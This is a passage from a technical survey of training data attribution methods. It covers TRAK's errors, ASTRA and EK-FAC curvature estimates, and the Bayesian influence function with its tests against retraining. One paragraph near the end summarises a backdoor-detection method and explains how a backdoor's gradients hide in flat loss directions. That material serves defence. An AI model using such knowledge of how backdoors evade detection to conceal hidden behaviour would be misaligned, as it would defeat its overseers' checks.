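Scaling makes every score wrong by 60% but changes no rank. The errors of only 0.1 swap c and d, which were nearly tied. All three methods identify a and b as the two most influential examples.

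Scaling preserves the ranking of groups as well as of single examples. The square root also keeps all five examples in order, but it ranks the group {a, e} below {b, c}, with totals of 3.87 and 4.21, although the true totals are 10.5 and 9.1. A method can therefore rank single examples perfectly and still get a poor LDS, which depends on sums.

### How large TRAK's errors are

Tong and colleagues study the removal of a single example, so their results do not cover interactions between examples. They assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples (d < n), that the data come from a model of the fitted form, and that the Hessian is well-conditioned near the trained parameters. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex in the model's output, but not necessarily in its parameters. They verify that linear models and networks with one hidden layer meet their conditions on the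 model.

The table compares two extremes, a training example identical to the query and one statistically independent of it. B is the length of the true parameter vector, which grows with model size. The entries show how each quantity scales, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Example identical to query | Example unrelated to query |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | B²/n | B/n |
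| Error from linearising | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from the Newton step | B²/n^1.5 | B/n^1.5 |
| TRAK score after projection | (B²/n)·(k/d) | (B/n)·√(k/d) |

The error from linearising is as large as the influence itself, and more data does not reduce this ratio. Under the assumptions, the discarded curvature of the outputs can be comparable to the curvature that remains, and the estimated parameter shift then stays wrong by some constant factor. But both the error and the true influence are B times smaller for unrelated examples than for related ones, so the estimated influences of the two groups remain far apart.

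The Newton step adds almost no error, partly because the theory's assumptions make every example's leverage shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. The theory therefore excludes the high-leverage case, where influence functions did worst in the regression experiments.

Projection shrinks the score of an example identical to the query more than the score of an unrelated one. Suppose that all gradients have length 1 in 10,000 dimensions, that the curvature is the same in every direction and that all examples have the same prediction error. An example identical to the query then has a score of 1. An unrelated example has a score of about 0.01 in magnitude, because random directions in 10,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Projecting onto 100 random directions reduces the first score to about 0.01 and the second to about 0.001, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to 10.

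In general, the ratio falls from B to B√(k/d), and distinguishing the two kinds of example requires k to be much larger than d/B². If we average the scores from M independently trained and projected models, only Mk has to be much larger than d/B². TRAK averages the factor ℓ_i′ separately from the rest of the score, which can bias the size of the scores however many models it uses, but does not change how the separation scales.

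Most training examples that matter to a query are related to it but not copies of it. Tong and colleagues find that an example whose input has a correlation of α with the query's has roughly α times the influence of an identical example. Before projection, a related example therefore stands out from unrelated ones only if α is well above 1/B. With B = 10, a correlation of 0.1 would not be enough.

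The same illustration shows how TRAK can find the top example and still have a low LDS. Suppose the training set contains one copy of the query and 50,000 unrelated examples, and the true effects add. The copy's score of 0.01 is still the highest after projection, because the random errors in the other scores rarely exceed 0.005. But the unrelated examples' weak influences together cause five-sixths of the variation between random halves of the data, and their projected scores are mostly noise, so the correlation between predicted and true effects is only about 0.11. Averaging over ten independent projections raises the correlation to about 0.33 and leaves the top example unchanged.

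### TRAK's scores in experiments

Tong and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with three classes, 100 features and 200 parameters. They removed 100 training examples one at a time and compared the effect on predictions for the removed example itself (an identical pair) with the effect on predictions for new, unrelated examples (unrelated pairs). The last column below divides the 5th percentile for identical pairs by the 95th percentile for unrelated pairs. A ratio above 1 means that about 95% of identical pairs score higher than about 95% of unrelated pairs.

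| Estimate | Identical, 5th percentile | Identical, 95th percentile | Unrelated, 95th percentile | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.111 | 0.607 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Linearised | 0.180 | 1.088 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Linearised, Newton step | 0.180 | 1.086 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected, k = 150 | 0.135 | 0.755 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected, k = 100 | 0.081 | 0.480 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected, k = 50 | 0.042 | 0.240 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
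| Projected, k = 20 | 0.012 | 0.114 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearising inflates all three percentiles by a similar factor, between 1.6 and 1.8, so it mostly rescales the scores and does little harm to the separation between the two kinds of example. The projection with k = 100 then shrinks the scores. The two errors partly cancel, so the projected scores are closer to the true sizes than the unprojected ones, but they separate the two kinds of example less well. More accurate magnitudes therefore don't guarantee a better ranking.

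These simulations have B² = 100, so the theory requires only that k be much larger than 2. By k = 50, the weaker identical pairs already overlap with the strongest unrelated ones. The condition describes how typical scores scale and is of little use for choosing k in a particular model.

The second experiment used CIFAR-10. Tong and colleagues reduced each image to 200 random features and fitted a classifier with 1,800 parameters, which reached a test accuracy of 38.7%. For each of 100 test images, they ranked the same 100 training images by the true effect of removing each one and by each approximation of that effect. The table shows how often each approximation picked the true top image, and how much of the true top 10 and top 50 it recovered.

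| Estimate | Same top image | Top-10 overlap | Top-50 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised | 74% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| Linearised, Newton step | 75% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| Projected, k = 1,350 | 68% | 57.6% | 67.4% |
| Projected, k = 900 | 44% | 47.3% | 62.8% |
| Projected, k = 450 | 26% | 34.3% | 58.6% |
| Random guessing | 1% | 10% | 50% |

Even without projection, no method recovered the exact order of the top 10 for any test image. With k = 450, the scores still found the top image much more reliably than guessing, but they were barely better than guessing at separating the upper half from the lower half. Searching a full training set would be harder than choosing among 100 images, because many more candidates would have nearly equal effects.

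Both experiments used multinomial logistic regression, in which each class score is linear in the parameters, so the linearisation error comes only from combining several class scores into one log-odds. The layers of a deep network add further curvature, and such networks usually have more parameters than training examples, a case the main theorems exclude. Tong and colleagues outline a version for larger models with a regularisation penalty and expect projection to have the same effect there, but do not extend the full theory to that case. Their results explain how TRAK can find influential examples despite large errors, but do not establish that it does so in a large language model.

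### Better curvature without higher-order terms

A first-order method may rank groups badly only because it estimates the Hessian poorly, and that estimate can be improved without higher-order terms. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tested this possibility with an algorithm called ASTRA.

An influence function needs the product of the inverse damped Hessian and the query gradient, x = (G + λI)⁻¹g_f, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. EK-FAC replaces G with a simplified matrix P, and extra computation cannot remove the resulting error. The alternative is to start from a guess and repeatedly correct it:

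x ← x − α[(G + λI)x − g_f]

The bracket is zero only when x is the exact product. But the step size α has to be small to keep the corrections stable in the steepest direction. If the damped curvature is 100 in that direction and 0.01 in a flat one, α can be at most about 0.01, and 1,000 iterations remove only about a tenth of the error in the flat direction. As with unfinished training, stopping after J iterations acts like extra damping of 1/(αJ). In this example the extra damping is 0.1, which is ten times the damped curvature in the flat direction.

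ASTRA multiplies each correction by the EK-FAC inverse, (P + λI)⁻¹, so that it takes larger steps in flat directions. It starts from the EK-FAC answer and usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, whereas the plain method can take thousands. The result is still an ordinary influence function, with no higher-order terms.

Wang and colleagues tested small networks on two regression datasets and two image datasets, a variant with noisy labels and unfinished training, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For each setting, they retrained on 100 random halves of the data with several seeds. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC with the same damping in almost all settings. With a single model, ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over several models often raised it to 0.6.

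The largest improvement was on the ResNet-9, where the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with averaged ASTRA scores. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers, which left more room for improvement. Some of the 0.35 gain may come from averaging over models. If ASTRA with a single model scored near the typical 0.5 on this network, better curvature alone added about 0.25.

Gains credited to higher-order effects should be compared with this figure. AirRep's advantage over the best gradient-based method, which Sun and colleagues attribute partly to interactions, was about 0.08 on the same scale. The pairwise term of Heo and colleagues produced larger gains, up to 0.67 in a different test. However, their network experiments, which included a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, used EK-FAC. The pairwise term applies the inverse Hessian twice, so if EK-FAC estimates the curvature in some direction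 at half its true value, the contribution from that direction is four times too large. Adding the pairwise term to ASTRA's more accurate parameter shifts would show how much of the gain remains.

Wang and colleagues also examined which directions of parameter space matter for the ranking. When they projected the solution onto the steeper directions, the LDS fell. During the iterations, the LDS kept rising after the steep directions had converged, as the flatter ones converged too. Heavy damping, early stopping and projections that keep only the steepest directions can therefore all worsen the ranking by suppressing the flatter directions. Tests that used poorly converged solutions may have made influence functions look less reliable than they are.

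Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, studied the sources of curvature error. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and added EK-FAC's simplifications of the Hessian one at a time. They also tested K-FAC, which lacks the eigenvalue correction. Better approximations consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the loss in score quality came from K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues.

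An example with a single weight shows how K-FAC can get the eigenvalues wrong. Suppose the weight's incoming activation is 1 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest, and the gradient at its output is also 1 on half and 0 on the rest. K-FAC treats the two as independent, so it multiplies their averages and estimates a curvature of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the activation and the gradient are always 1 on the same examples, the true curvature is 0.5. If they are never 1 together, it is 0, and K-FAC assigns curvature to a flat direction. EK-FAC measures the product directly, so it gives the right value in both cases.

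In these tiny networks, a poor estimate of the remaining curvature was more harmful than treating the outputs as linear, which TRAK also does. The relative harm may differ in larger networks.

### Finding examples and predicting changes

Accurate eigenvalues may matter less for retrieving relevant text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact. They then tested whether influence scores from plain gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar (another Hessian approximation) picked out those sentences. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues did not clearly improve the results, so they left the correction out.

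This is consistent with the digits experiment. Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients and scaled them to unit length, which removes much of the information about the size of an effect, and they judged the scores by how relevant the top examples were. Those examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact itself. The test also assumes that individual examples carry the property, so it is not designed to detect properties that arise from interactions between them.

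A ranked list is enough for someone who will read the top documents or check them for wrong labels. But deciding whether to delete those documents may require knowing whether the model's error rate would rise by 0.1% or 10%, which a ranking doesn't show. Dividing payments among data providers requires the right ratios between scores, though not their absolute sizes. Tong and colleagues caution that their results don't support exact rankings or exact monetary valuation.

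A few retraining runs can correct the magnitudes if every score is wrong by about the same factor. In the three-class simulation, dividing the linearised scores by 1.7 brings all three percentiles in the table within 7% of the true values. After projection to k = 50, no single factor works. Multiplying by 2.6 roughly corrects the identical pairs but raises the 95th percentile for unrelated pairs to 0.122, nearly twice the true 0.067. A correction fitted to the strongest examples could therefore give a badly wrong prediction for a group made up mostly of weakly related documents.

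## Averaging over nearby parameters: the Bayesian influence function

TRAK, EK-FAC and ASTRA all describe the loss by its slopes and curvature at the trained parameters. Kreer and colleagues instead sample many parameter settings near that point and measure how the losses on different examples vary together. Their Bayesian influence function (BIF) needs no Hessian, so it is defined even where the Hessian has no inverse. It also depends on the cubic and higher terms of the loss, which the Hessian leaves out. It is much less clear whether those terms help it predict the results of retraining.

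### From a derivative to a covariance

The influence function describes how the minimum of the loss moves when an example's weight changes. The BIF describes how an average moves. It replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameters, in which settings with a lower loss are more likely:

p(θ) ∝ φ(θ)·exp(−Σ w_j ℓ_j(θ))

Here w_j is the weight of example j, normally 1, and φ is a prior, a distribution over parameters that does not depend on the data. If each loss is a negative log-probability, p is the Bayesian posterior.

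The average of the target, E[f], is a ratio of two integrals. The numerator integrates f(θ)φ(θ)exp(−Σ w_j ℓ_j(θ)), and the denominator integrates the same expression without f. Differentiating either one with respect to w_i brings down a factor of −ℓ_i, and the quotient rule then gives

dE[f]/dw_i = −E[fℓ_i] + E[f]·E[ℓ_i] = −Cov(ℓ_i, f)

This is the BIF. Removing an example lowers its weight, so the predicted effect of removal is +Cov(ℓ_i, f). The identity long predates its use on neural networks. Its proof, also given in *poscosea* (2026), requires only that the derivative and the integral can be swapped. *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (Giordano and Broderick, 2023) uses the same covariances to estimate how much a posterior average would vary between samples of data.

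In the example of the ten numbers, eight 0s and two 10s, the posterior with a flat prior is a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1/10. Values of θ above 2 have a lower loss on a 10, so θ and that loss have a negative covariance. The covariance is −0.8, exactly the influence function's score for removing one 10. The two methods agree here because the loss is quadratic and the target is linear.

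### Sampling near a trained model

The full posterior of a neural network covers an enormous range of different networks, and nobody can sample from all of it. People also usually want to know about the model they have. Kreer and colleagues therefore centre the prior on the trained parameters:

p_γ(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ̂‖²)

The localisation strength γ controls how far the samples move from θ̂. Damping adds the same penalty to an influence function, so the local BIF and a damped score both describe a response near the existing model.

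To draw samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step is

θ ← θ − (ε/2)·[nβ·g_B(θ) + γ(θ − θ̂)] + noise

where ε is the step size, g_B is the average gradient on a random batch, and the noise has variance ε in every coordinate. The bracket pulls the parameters towards low loss and towards θ̂, while the noise pushes them away. With small steps and a long enough run, the settings that the chain visits follow the local distribution. The inverse temperature β rescales the loss, and Kreer and colleagues tune nβ as a single number, a kind of effective dataset size. At each step they record the loss on every training example and every query. The covariance between two of these lists is the estimated influence, so one set of chains covers all pairs.

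The settings differ widely between experiments. Pythia is a family of open language models, and Inception-v1 is an image classifier.

| Experiment | Total draws | nβ | γ | γ/nβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, retraining | 400 | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Pythia-14M, retraining | 1,200 | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |
| Inception-v1, inspecting images | 15,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pythia-2.8B, inspecting text | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
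| Pythia models, timing | 2,000 | 30 | 300 | 10 |

The last column gives the damping that would have the same effect on the Hessian of the average loss. For the ResNet-9 it is 50, so the localising penalty outweighs the data in every direction where the average loss has curvature below 50. In those directions the local BIF is close to a plain dot product of gradients divided by γ.

If the penalty dominated in every direction, each draw would be a random displacement of the parameters, and each loss would change by its gradient times that displacement. Estimating a covariance from 400 such draws would be the same calculation as projecting the gradients onto 400 random directions and comparing the results, as TRAK does, and would have the same kind of noise. With 400 independent draws, the estimated correlation between two unrelated examples would typically be off by about 1/√400 = 0.05. Successive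 SGLD draws resemble each other, so the real error is larger.

### What the extra terms measure

To relate the BIF to the influence function, Kreer and colleagues approximate the posterior by a normal distribution centred on θ̂ with covariance H⁻¹ (a Laplace approximation). They then expand ℓ_i and f in powers of θ − θ̂ and take the covariance of each pair of terms:

BIF ≈ −g_fᵀH⁻¹g_i − ½tr(H_f H⁻¹H_i H⁻¹) − further terms

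The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The leading term is the influence function in their sign convention, and it comes from the linear parts of ℓ_i and f. The trace term comes from the quadratic parts of both functions. In the local version, H + γI replaces H, so the leading term becomes the damped influence function.

The trace term describes a change in the posterior's spread. In the ten-number example with the target ½θ², the influence function predicts that removing one 10 changes the target by −1.6. The trace term adds 0.005, for a total of −1.595. Removing a number increases the posterior's variance from 1/10 to 1/9, and because the target curves upwards, the wider spread raises its average slightly. A single retrained model has no spread, so the term has no counterpart in an ordinary retraining experiment. It could matter when averaging over many training runs,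 provided that those runs scatter roughly as the posterior does.

The expansion is also incomplete at its own order. H grows in proportion to n, so the leading term shrinks like 1/n and the trace term like 1/n². But a normal distribution ignores the third and fourth derivatives of the training loss, which change the shape of the posterior. Consider one parameter, and let h, t and q be the second, third and fourth derivatives of L at the minimum. The variance of the parameter is then

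1/h − q/(2h³) + t²/h⁴ + smaller terms

All three derivatives are proportional to n, so both corrections shrink like 1/n², just as the trace term does. They multiply the slopes of ℓ_i and f, and so enter the BIF even if neither function is curved. (Some of the "further terms" are of order 1/n² too, such as the one that pairs the linear part of f with the cubic part of ℓ_i.)

The omitted corrections can be larger than the trace term. Suppose 100 examples have an average loss of ½w² + ¼w⁴, and the removed example's loss and the target are both w + ½w². The influence function gives a change of 0.01, and the trace term raises this to 0.01005. But the loss's fourth derivative makes the posterior narrower and subtracts 0.0003, six times as much as the trace term adds. The exact covariance is 0.00977, so the trace term alone moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

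None of this affects the sampled BIF, which includes every term of the covariance. Kreer and colleagues also say that the normal approximation is invalid for neural networks and that the expansion captures only part of what the exact formula contains. But the trace term is not the whole second-order correction, so computing it separately and adding it to an influence score would not reliably improve the score.

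The claim that the leading term dominates with enough data assumes a fixed number of parameters. If we replace the ten numbers with 1,000 vectors of 10,000 entries each, every entry contributes to the trace term, which reaches ½ × 10,000/1,000² = 0.005. The leading term is only 0.001 for two gradients whose dot product is 1. In this example the trace term is the same for every training vector, so it cannot change their ranking. In a network, each example has its own curvature, so the ranking could change.

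*The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) bounds the error of the normal approximation using two quantities, one for the third derivative and one for the fourth. Both are proportional to d/√n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. For Kreer and colleagues' ResNet-9, which has almost two million parameters and 47,500 training images, d/√n is about 9,000. The approximation could still be good if the derivatives are tiny, but the dataset is too small for the bound to guarantee this without that condition.

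### A minimum with no curvature

The BIF should have its clearest advantage in singular models such as neural networks, where some directions have no curvature. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its training loss is L = n·w⁴/4, whose minimum is at w = 0. The second derivative, 3nw², is zero there, so the influence function would have to divide by zero.

Removing an example whose loss is w changes the total loss to n·w⁴/4 − w. The example has a slope of 1, which the slopes of the other examples cancel in the full dataset. The new loss has its minimum where nw³ = 1, at w = n^(−1/3). With n = 1,000, the trained parameter moves from 0 to 0.1.

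The BIF predicts a shift equal to the covariance of w with itself, which is its variance under exp(−n·w⁴/4). This is about 0.676/√n, or 0.021 when n = 1,000. The prediction is finite and has the right sign, but it is less than a quarter of the distance the minimum moves. The relative error grows with more data, because n^(−1/2) falls faster than n^(−1/3). With a million examples, the minimum moves by 0.01 and the BIF predicts 0.0007.

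The BIF predicts the change in the posterior average of w almost exactly. Removing the example shifts that average by 0.021, and the higher-order terms in the data weight change this by only 0.3%. The posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is larger than the whole movement of the minimum, so tilting it slightly moves its peak much further than its average. Near a flat minimum, these two shifts can differ by any factor.

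Lowering the temperature does not make the first-order estimate accurate. As β increases, the posterior narrows around its peak and the true shift of the average approaches 0.1, but the first-order estimate grows without limit, in proportion to √β. It equals 0.1 at a β of about 22 and is too large at any higher β. The minimum moves as the cube root of the weight removed, which has infinite slope at zero, so no finite derivative can describe the movement.

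Adding the localising penalty allows a comparison with the damped influence function.

| γ | Damped influence function | Local BIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0.0214 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0189 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0082 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000997 |

The damped score is 1/γ, which matches the true movement at γ = 10 by coincidence. The local BIF is much less sensitive to γ while γ is small, because the quartic loss limits how far the samples spread. When γ is large, the two methods agree, because the samples stay so close to zero that the quartic term hardly changes. A large γ therefore removes the effects that distinguish the BIF from a damped influence function. The ResNet-9 and Pythia-14M experiments used the largest values of γ in the paper.

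### Predictions for groups are still sums

The BIF is a first derivative with respect to the data weights. Covariance is linear, so the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' covariances, however complicated the loss is. For the two 10s and the target ½θ², that sum is −3.19, compared with −3.2 for the influence function. The true change is −2 for a retrained model and −1.99 for the posterior average. Including every parameter term barely changes the error, because the error comes from an interaction between examples.

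The next term in the expansion is available in the same form. Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, writes the change in a posterior average when several weights change at once. For a removed group S, it reads

change in E[f] ≈ Σ Cov(f, ℓ_i) + ½ΣΣ K(f, ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

with both sums over the members of S. K is the third joint cumulant, the average product of the three quantities' deviations from their means. It measures how much the covariance between f and ℓ_i would change if example j were gone. For the two 10s, the second sum adds 0.64 and brings the estimate to −2.55. The ordinary second-order formula gave −2.56. They nearly coincide because the cumulant contains the group's departing curvature and the curvature of the target, along with a small effect of the changing spread. When the loss is not quadratic, it includes the third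 derivative as well. *Bias correction of posterior means using MCMC outputs* (2024) continues to the third order, which requires a fourth-order cumulant.

In principle, computing the pairwise correction for a group needs no new sampling. The group's loss at each draw is the sum of its members' recorded losses, so a single pass through the records gives the correction without listing the pairs. Kreer and colleagues did not try this. One obstacle is noise, because the third cumulant, which measures skewness, is usually much smaller than the covariance, while its sampling error is about as large as the covariance's. Another is the choice of temperature, set by β. Changing β multiplies all the covariances by the same factor, which preserves their ranking, but it multiplies the pairwise term by a different factor, so a badly chosen β would give interactions too much or too little weight.

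One could also skip the expansion and weight each draw by exp(L_S), where L_S is the group's summed loss, which gives the posterior without the group exactly. This works for one example or a few. For a large group, a few draws soon determine the answer, because a draw whose summed loss is 5 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight.

Giordano and Broderick give another reason to be cautious about first-order scores in large models. They argue that when a model has many parameters that each describe only a small part of the data, the variance estimate built from these scores is generally inconsistent, meaning it does not converge to the right value as the data grow. The estimate was still often useful in practice.

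A Bayesian method can avoid additivity by scoring groups directly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a group by how much withholding it increases uncertainty in the prediction on a query. It linearises the network so that this uncertainty has a closed form. The score is half the logarithm of the ratio of the prediction's variance without the group to its variance with the group. Suppose that ten copies of the query are the only relevant training data, and that the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1. The variance of the prediction is then 1/11. Withholding one copy raises the variance to 1/10, for a score of 0.048. Withholding all ten raises it to 1, for a score of 1.20, which is two and a half times the sum of the ten separate scores.

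This score captures the redundancy that a sum of BIF scores misses, but its scope is narrower. In the regression version that Tailor and colleagues use, the uncertainty depends on the inputs and not on the labels. The score is also never negative, so it cannot show whether removing a group would make the prediction better or worse.

### Tests against retraining

The main test of the BIF uses a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. Kreer and colleagues computed scores for training sets of several sizes, retrained the network on 100 random subsets and used all 10,000 test images as queries. They repeated the procedure five times with different seeds. The BIF and EK-FAC had similar linear datamodeling scores (LDS). EK-FAC scored slightly higher on larger datasets, though within the margin of error, and the BIF scored higher on smaller ones. Both consistently beat TRAK and plain gradient similarity,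 but TRAK used only one model in this test and normally averages over several.

If higher-order terms mattered, one would expect an advantage on small datasets, where each example has more weight. Kreer and colleagues call that explanation tempting but say they cannot rule out approximation errors, such as those in EK-FAC's factorisation, or "some other more mundane difference between the techniques". Approximation errors can be large, judging by how much ASTRA improved on EK-FAC for the same type of network without adding higher-order terms.

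Damping is one difference between the methods that is unrelated to higher-order terms. The EK-FAC scores used a damping factor of 10⁻⁸, while the localisation in the BIF amounts to a damping of 50 on the average loss. Comparing the BIF with an accurately solved influence function instead of EK-FAC, at equal damping, would come much closer to isolating the effect of the higher-order terms.

Kreer and colleagues also retrained their models for only one epoch, after training the original for eight. In their tests of the sampler's settings, the smallest subsets held 475 images, fewer than one batch of 1,024, so an epoch allowed at most one gradient step. After so few steps, curvature has had little effect on the parameters, and a heavily damped inverse Hessian describes the response better than a nearly undamped one. This could favour the BIF on small datasets independently of any cubic or quartic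 terms. But it can't fully explain the BIF's advantage, because gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, should then have done well too.

The LDS also differed a lot between repetitions with different seeds, although the methods rose and fell together within each repetition. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general do not capture the real effect of individual examples. Noise in the retrained models probably contributes too. Hong and colleagues retrain several times on each subset and average the outcomes, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this noise.

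Kreer and colleagues print a formula for the LDS that correlates across queries for each subset and then averages over subsets. The standard formula, which *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) also uses, correlates across subsets for each query. The difference matters because some images are hard whatever the training set. Suppose three images have losses near 1, 2 and 3 whichever subset the model is trained on. A method that predicts this order scores a perfect 1 by the printed formula, even if it gets the effect of every change in the training data backwards and would score −1 by the standard one.

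The formula may be a slip. In the paper's language-model test, the scores have standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.13. Correlations over 100 subsets would vary by about 0.10 by chance alone, whereas correlations over the same 256 queries should barely change from subset to subset. If the reported deviations are those of the correlations being averaged, they suggest that the paper used the standard calculation, which correlates over subsets.

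The BIF was clearly outperformed in that test. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 4,096 sequences of Wikipedia text, then repeated the fine-tuning on 100 random halves of the data.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 |
| Local BIF | 0.110 |

The BIF's score is the best from a wide search over sampler settings, so a user who could not check against retraining would probably do worse. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling methods for language models, not to the BIF itself. The comparison with gradient similarity partly supports this. With localisation this strong, a perfectly sampled BIF should behave much like a dot product of gradients, so its score of about half that of gradient similarity suggests a fault in the estimate. The cause could be sampling noise, or varying only the attention weights when fine-tuning changed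 every parameter. But higher-order terms would contribute little to a BIF that behaves like gradient similarity.

### Lemons and oranges

The BIF and EK-FAC often agree on individual images. When Kreer and colleagues compared them on Inception-v1, both methods ranked the same training image as the most influential for three of the four query images shown. But they sometimes gave the influence opposite signs. For a photograph of a lemon, training images of oranges helped the model according to the BIF but hurt it according to EK-FAC.

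Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different levels of detail. Oranges help a model learn to recognise fruit but make it harder for the model to tell one fruit from another. They also expect the sampler's settings to determine which level the BIF reflects.

A damped influence function can produce the same reversal without any higher-order terms. Suppose the average loss has a curvature of 100 in a direction that separates fruit from everything else, and 1 in a direction that separates lemons from oranges. Let the lemon's gradient be (1, 0.3) and the orange's (1, −0.3). Without damping, the predicted effect of removing the orange on the lemon's loss is 1/100 − 0.09/1 = −0.08, so the orange is harmful. With a damping of 100, the prediction becomes 1/200 − 0.09/101 = +0.004, so the orange is helpful. The sign changes because the inverse Hessian amplifies the low-curvature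 direction that separates lemons from oranges, and damping removes most of that amplification. The BIF's settings for Inception-v1 amount to a damping of exactly 100, so the sign disagreements are not good evidence that the BIF detects interactions that the Hessian misses.

The sign of an influence can also change during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the BIF to follow these changes. For language models, it replaces the covariance with a correlation, which was more stable and easier to track. The correlation divides the covariance by each example's own variability, which makes pairs easier to compare, but the sum of the scores no longer estimates the effect of removing a group.

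### Cost and samplers

The BIF takes less computation than EK-FAC for large models and more for large datasets. On the ResNet-9, EK-FAC was about five times as fast. Kreer and colleagues also timed both methods on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. For the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times as fast and used the same amount of GPU memory. Most of the difference in time came from fitting EK-FAC's matrices, which also took up 41 GiB of disk space for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

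But EK-FAC fits those matrices only once, whereas the BIF must compute the loss on every training example at every draw. With 2,000 draws, each document requires 2,000 forward passes, which is nearly 700 times the computation of a single gradient if a gradient takes about as long as three forward passes. The BIF therefore suits a shortlist of candidate documents better than a whole training corpus. In their conference slides, Kreer and colleagues put the current limits at about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

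The BIF also gives an influence for every pair of tokens without extra sampling. In Pythia-2.8B, the strongest correlations linked words with their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numerals with their spellings. But the speed advantage is largest at model sizes where nobody has checked the scores against retraining. On one test query, in which an assistant describes its objective, neither method's top training sequences made obvious sense, and the BIF's seemed to rank highly mostly because they shared tokens with the query.

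The most direct way to improve the scores is to improve the sampling. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares plain SGLD with a version that adapts the step size of each parameter, as the optimiser RMSProp does. The adaptive version gave more consistent results across step sizes. When the steps were too large, it returned undefined values, which are easy to notice, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. Kreer and colleagues also found that the adaptive version works over a wider range of settings. However, *From Global to Local* measured the local learning coefficient, which describes how complex a model is near its trained parameters, rather than attribution scores. Its results therefore show that the adaptive sampler is steadier, but not that it makes attributions more accurate.

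γ is harder to choose because it is part of the definition of the local BIF, so even a perfect sampler would give different answers for different values. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), estimates of the learning coefficient for one trained model changed steadily with the logarithm of γ. The ranking of examples may be less sensitive to γ. For the ResNet-9, Kreer and colleagues found that the LDS stayed about the same over a wide range of γ and nβ, as long as they discarded the first 100 draws and the losses had settled. But for Pythia-14M, the LDS depended strongly on the settings.

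Independent tests of the BIF against retraining are hard to find, but the sampler has had another use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses it to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. The method perturbs the parameters with SGLD and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on a small set of trusted examples. A low correlation suggests that the model is processing the input in an unusual way. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method reached an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best.

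This is good evidence that loss correlations near a trained model carry information about how it works. However, the explanation from Lyons Keenan and colleagues uses only the leading term, the damped influence function, which needs gradients and a Hessian but no cubic or higher terms. A backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, so they argue that its gradients lie mostly in directions where the loss on trusted data is flat, and therefore overlap little with the gradients of trusted examples.

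## Influence that changes sign during training

An influence score usually describes a finished model, but it can also be calculated at any checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved partway through training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues measured the Bayesian influence function (BIF), the covariance of two losses over nearby parameters, at successive checkpoints. They found that a training example can improve the model's performance on a query early in training and worsen it later.

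They predicted these reversals from a theory of singular models, in which the Hessian does not fully describe the loss. Ordinary gradients change sign in the same way, so a reversal alone does not show that attribution needs terms beyond the Hessian.

### Why a model might learn in stages

The prediction comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which describes how a Bayesian posterior divides its probability between different solutions as the amount of data grows. After n examples, the region around a solution has a free energy of roughly

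F = n·(average loss) + λ·log n

and the region with the lowest free energy gets nearly all the probability. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the complexity of the solution. It is low when many nearby parameter settings do almost equally well.

If the Hessian is invertible at every solution, λ is half the number of parameters at each one. The log n terms then cancel in a comparison of two solutions, and more data mostly narrows the posterior around the best one. In a singular model, λ differs between solutions, so the posterior can favour a simple solution at first and switch to a more complex one as the amount of data grows.

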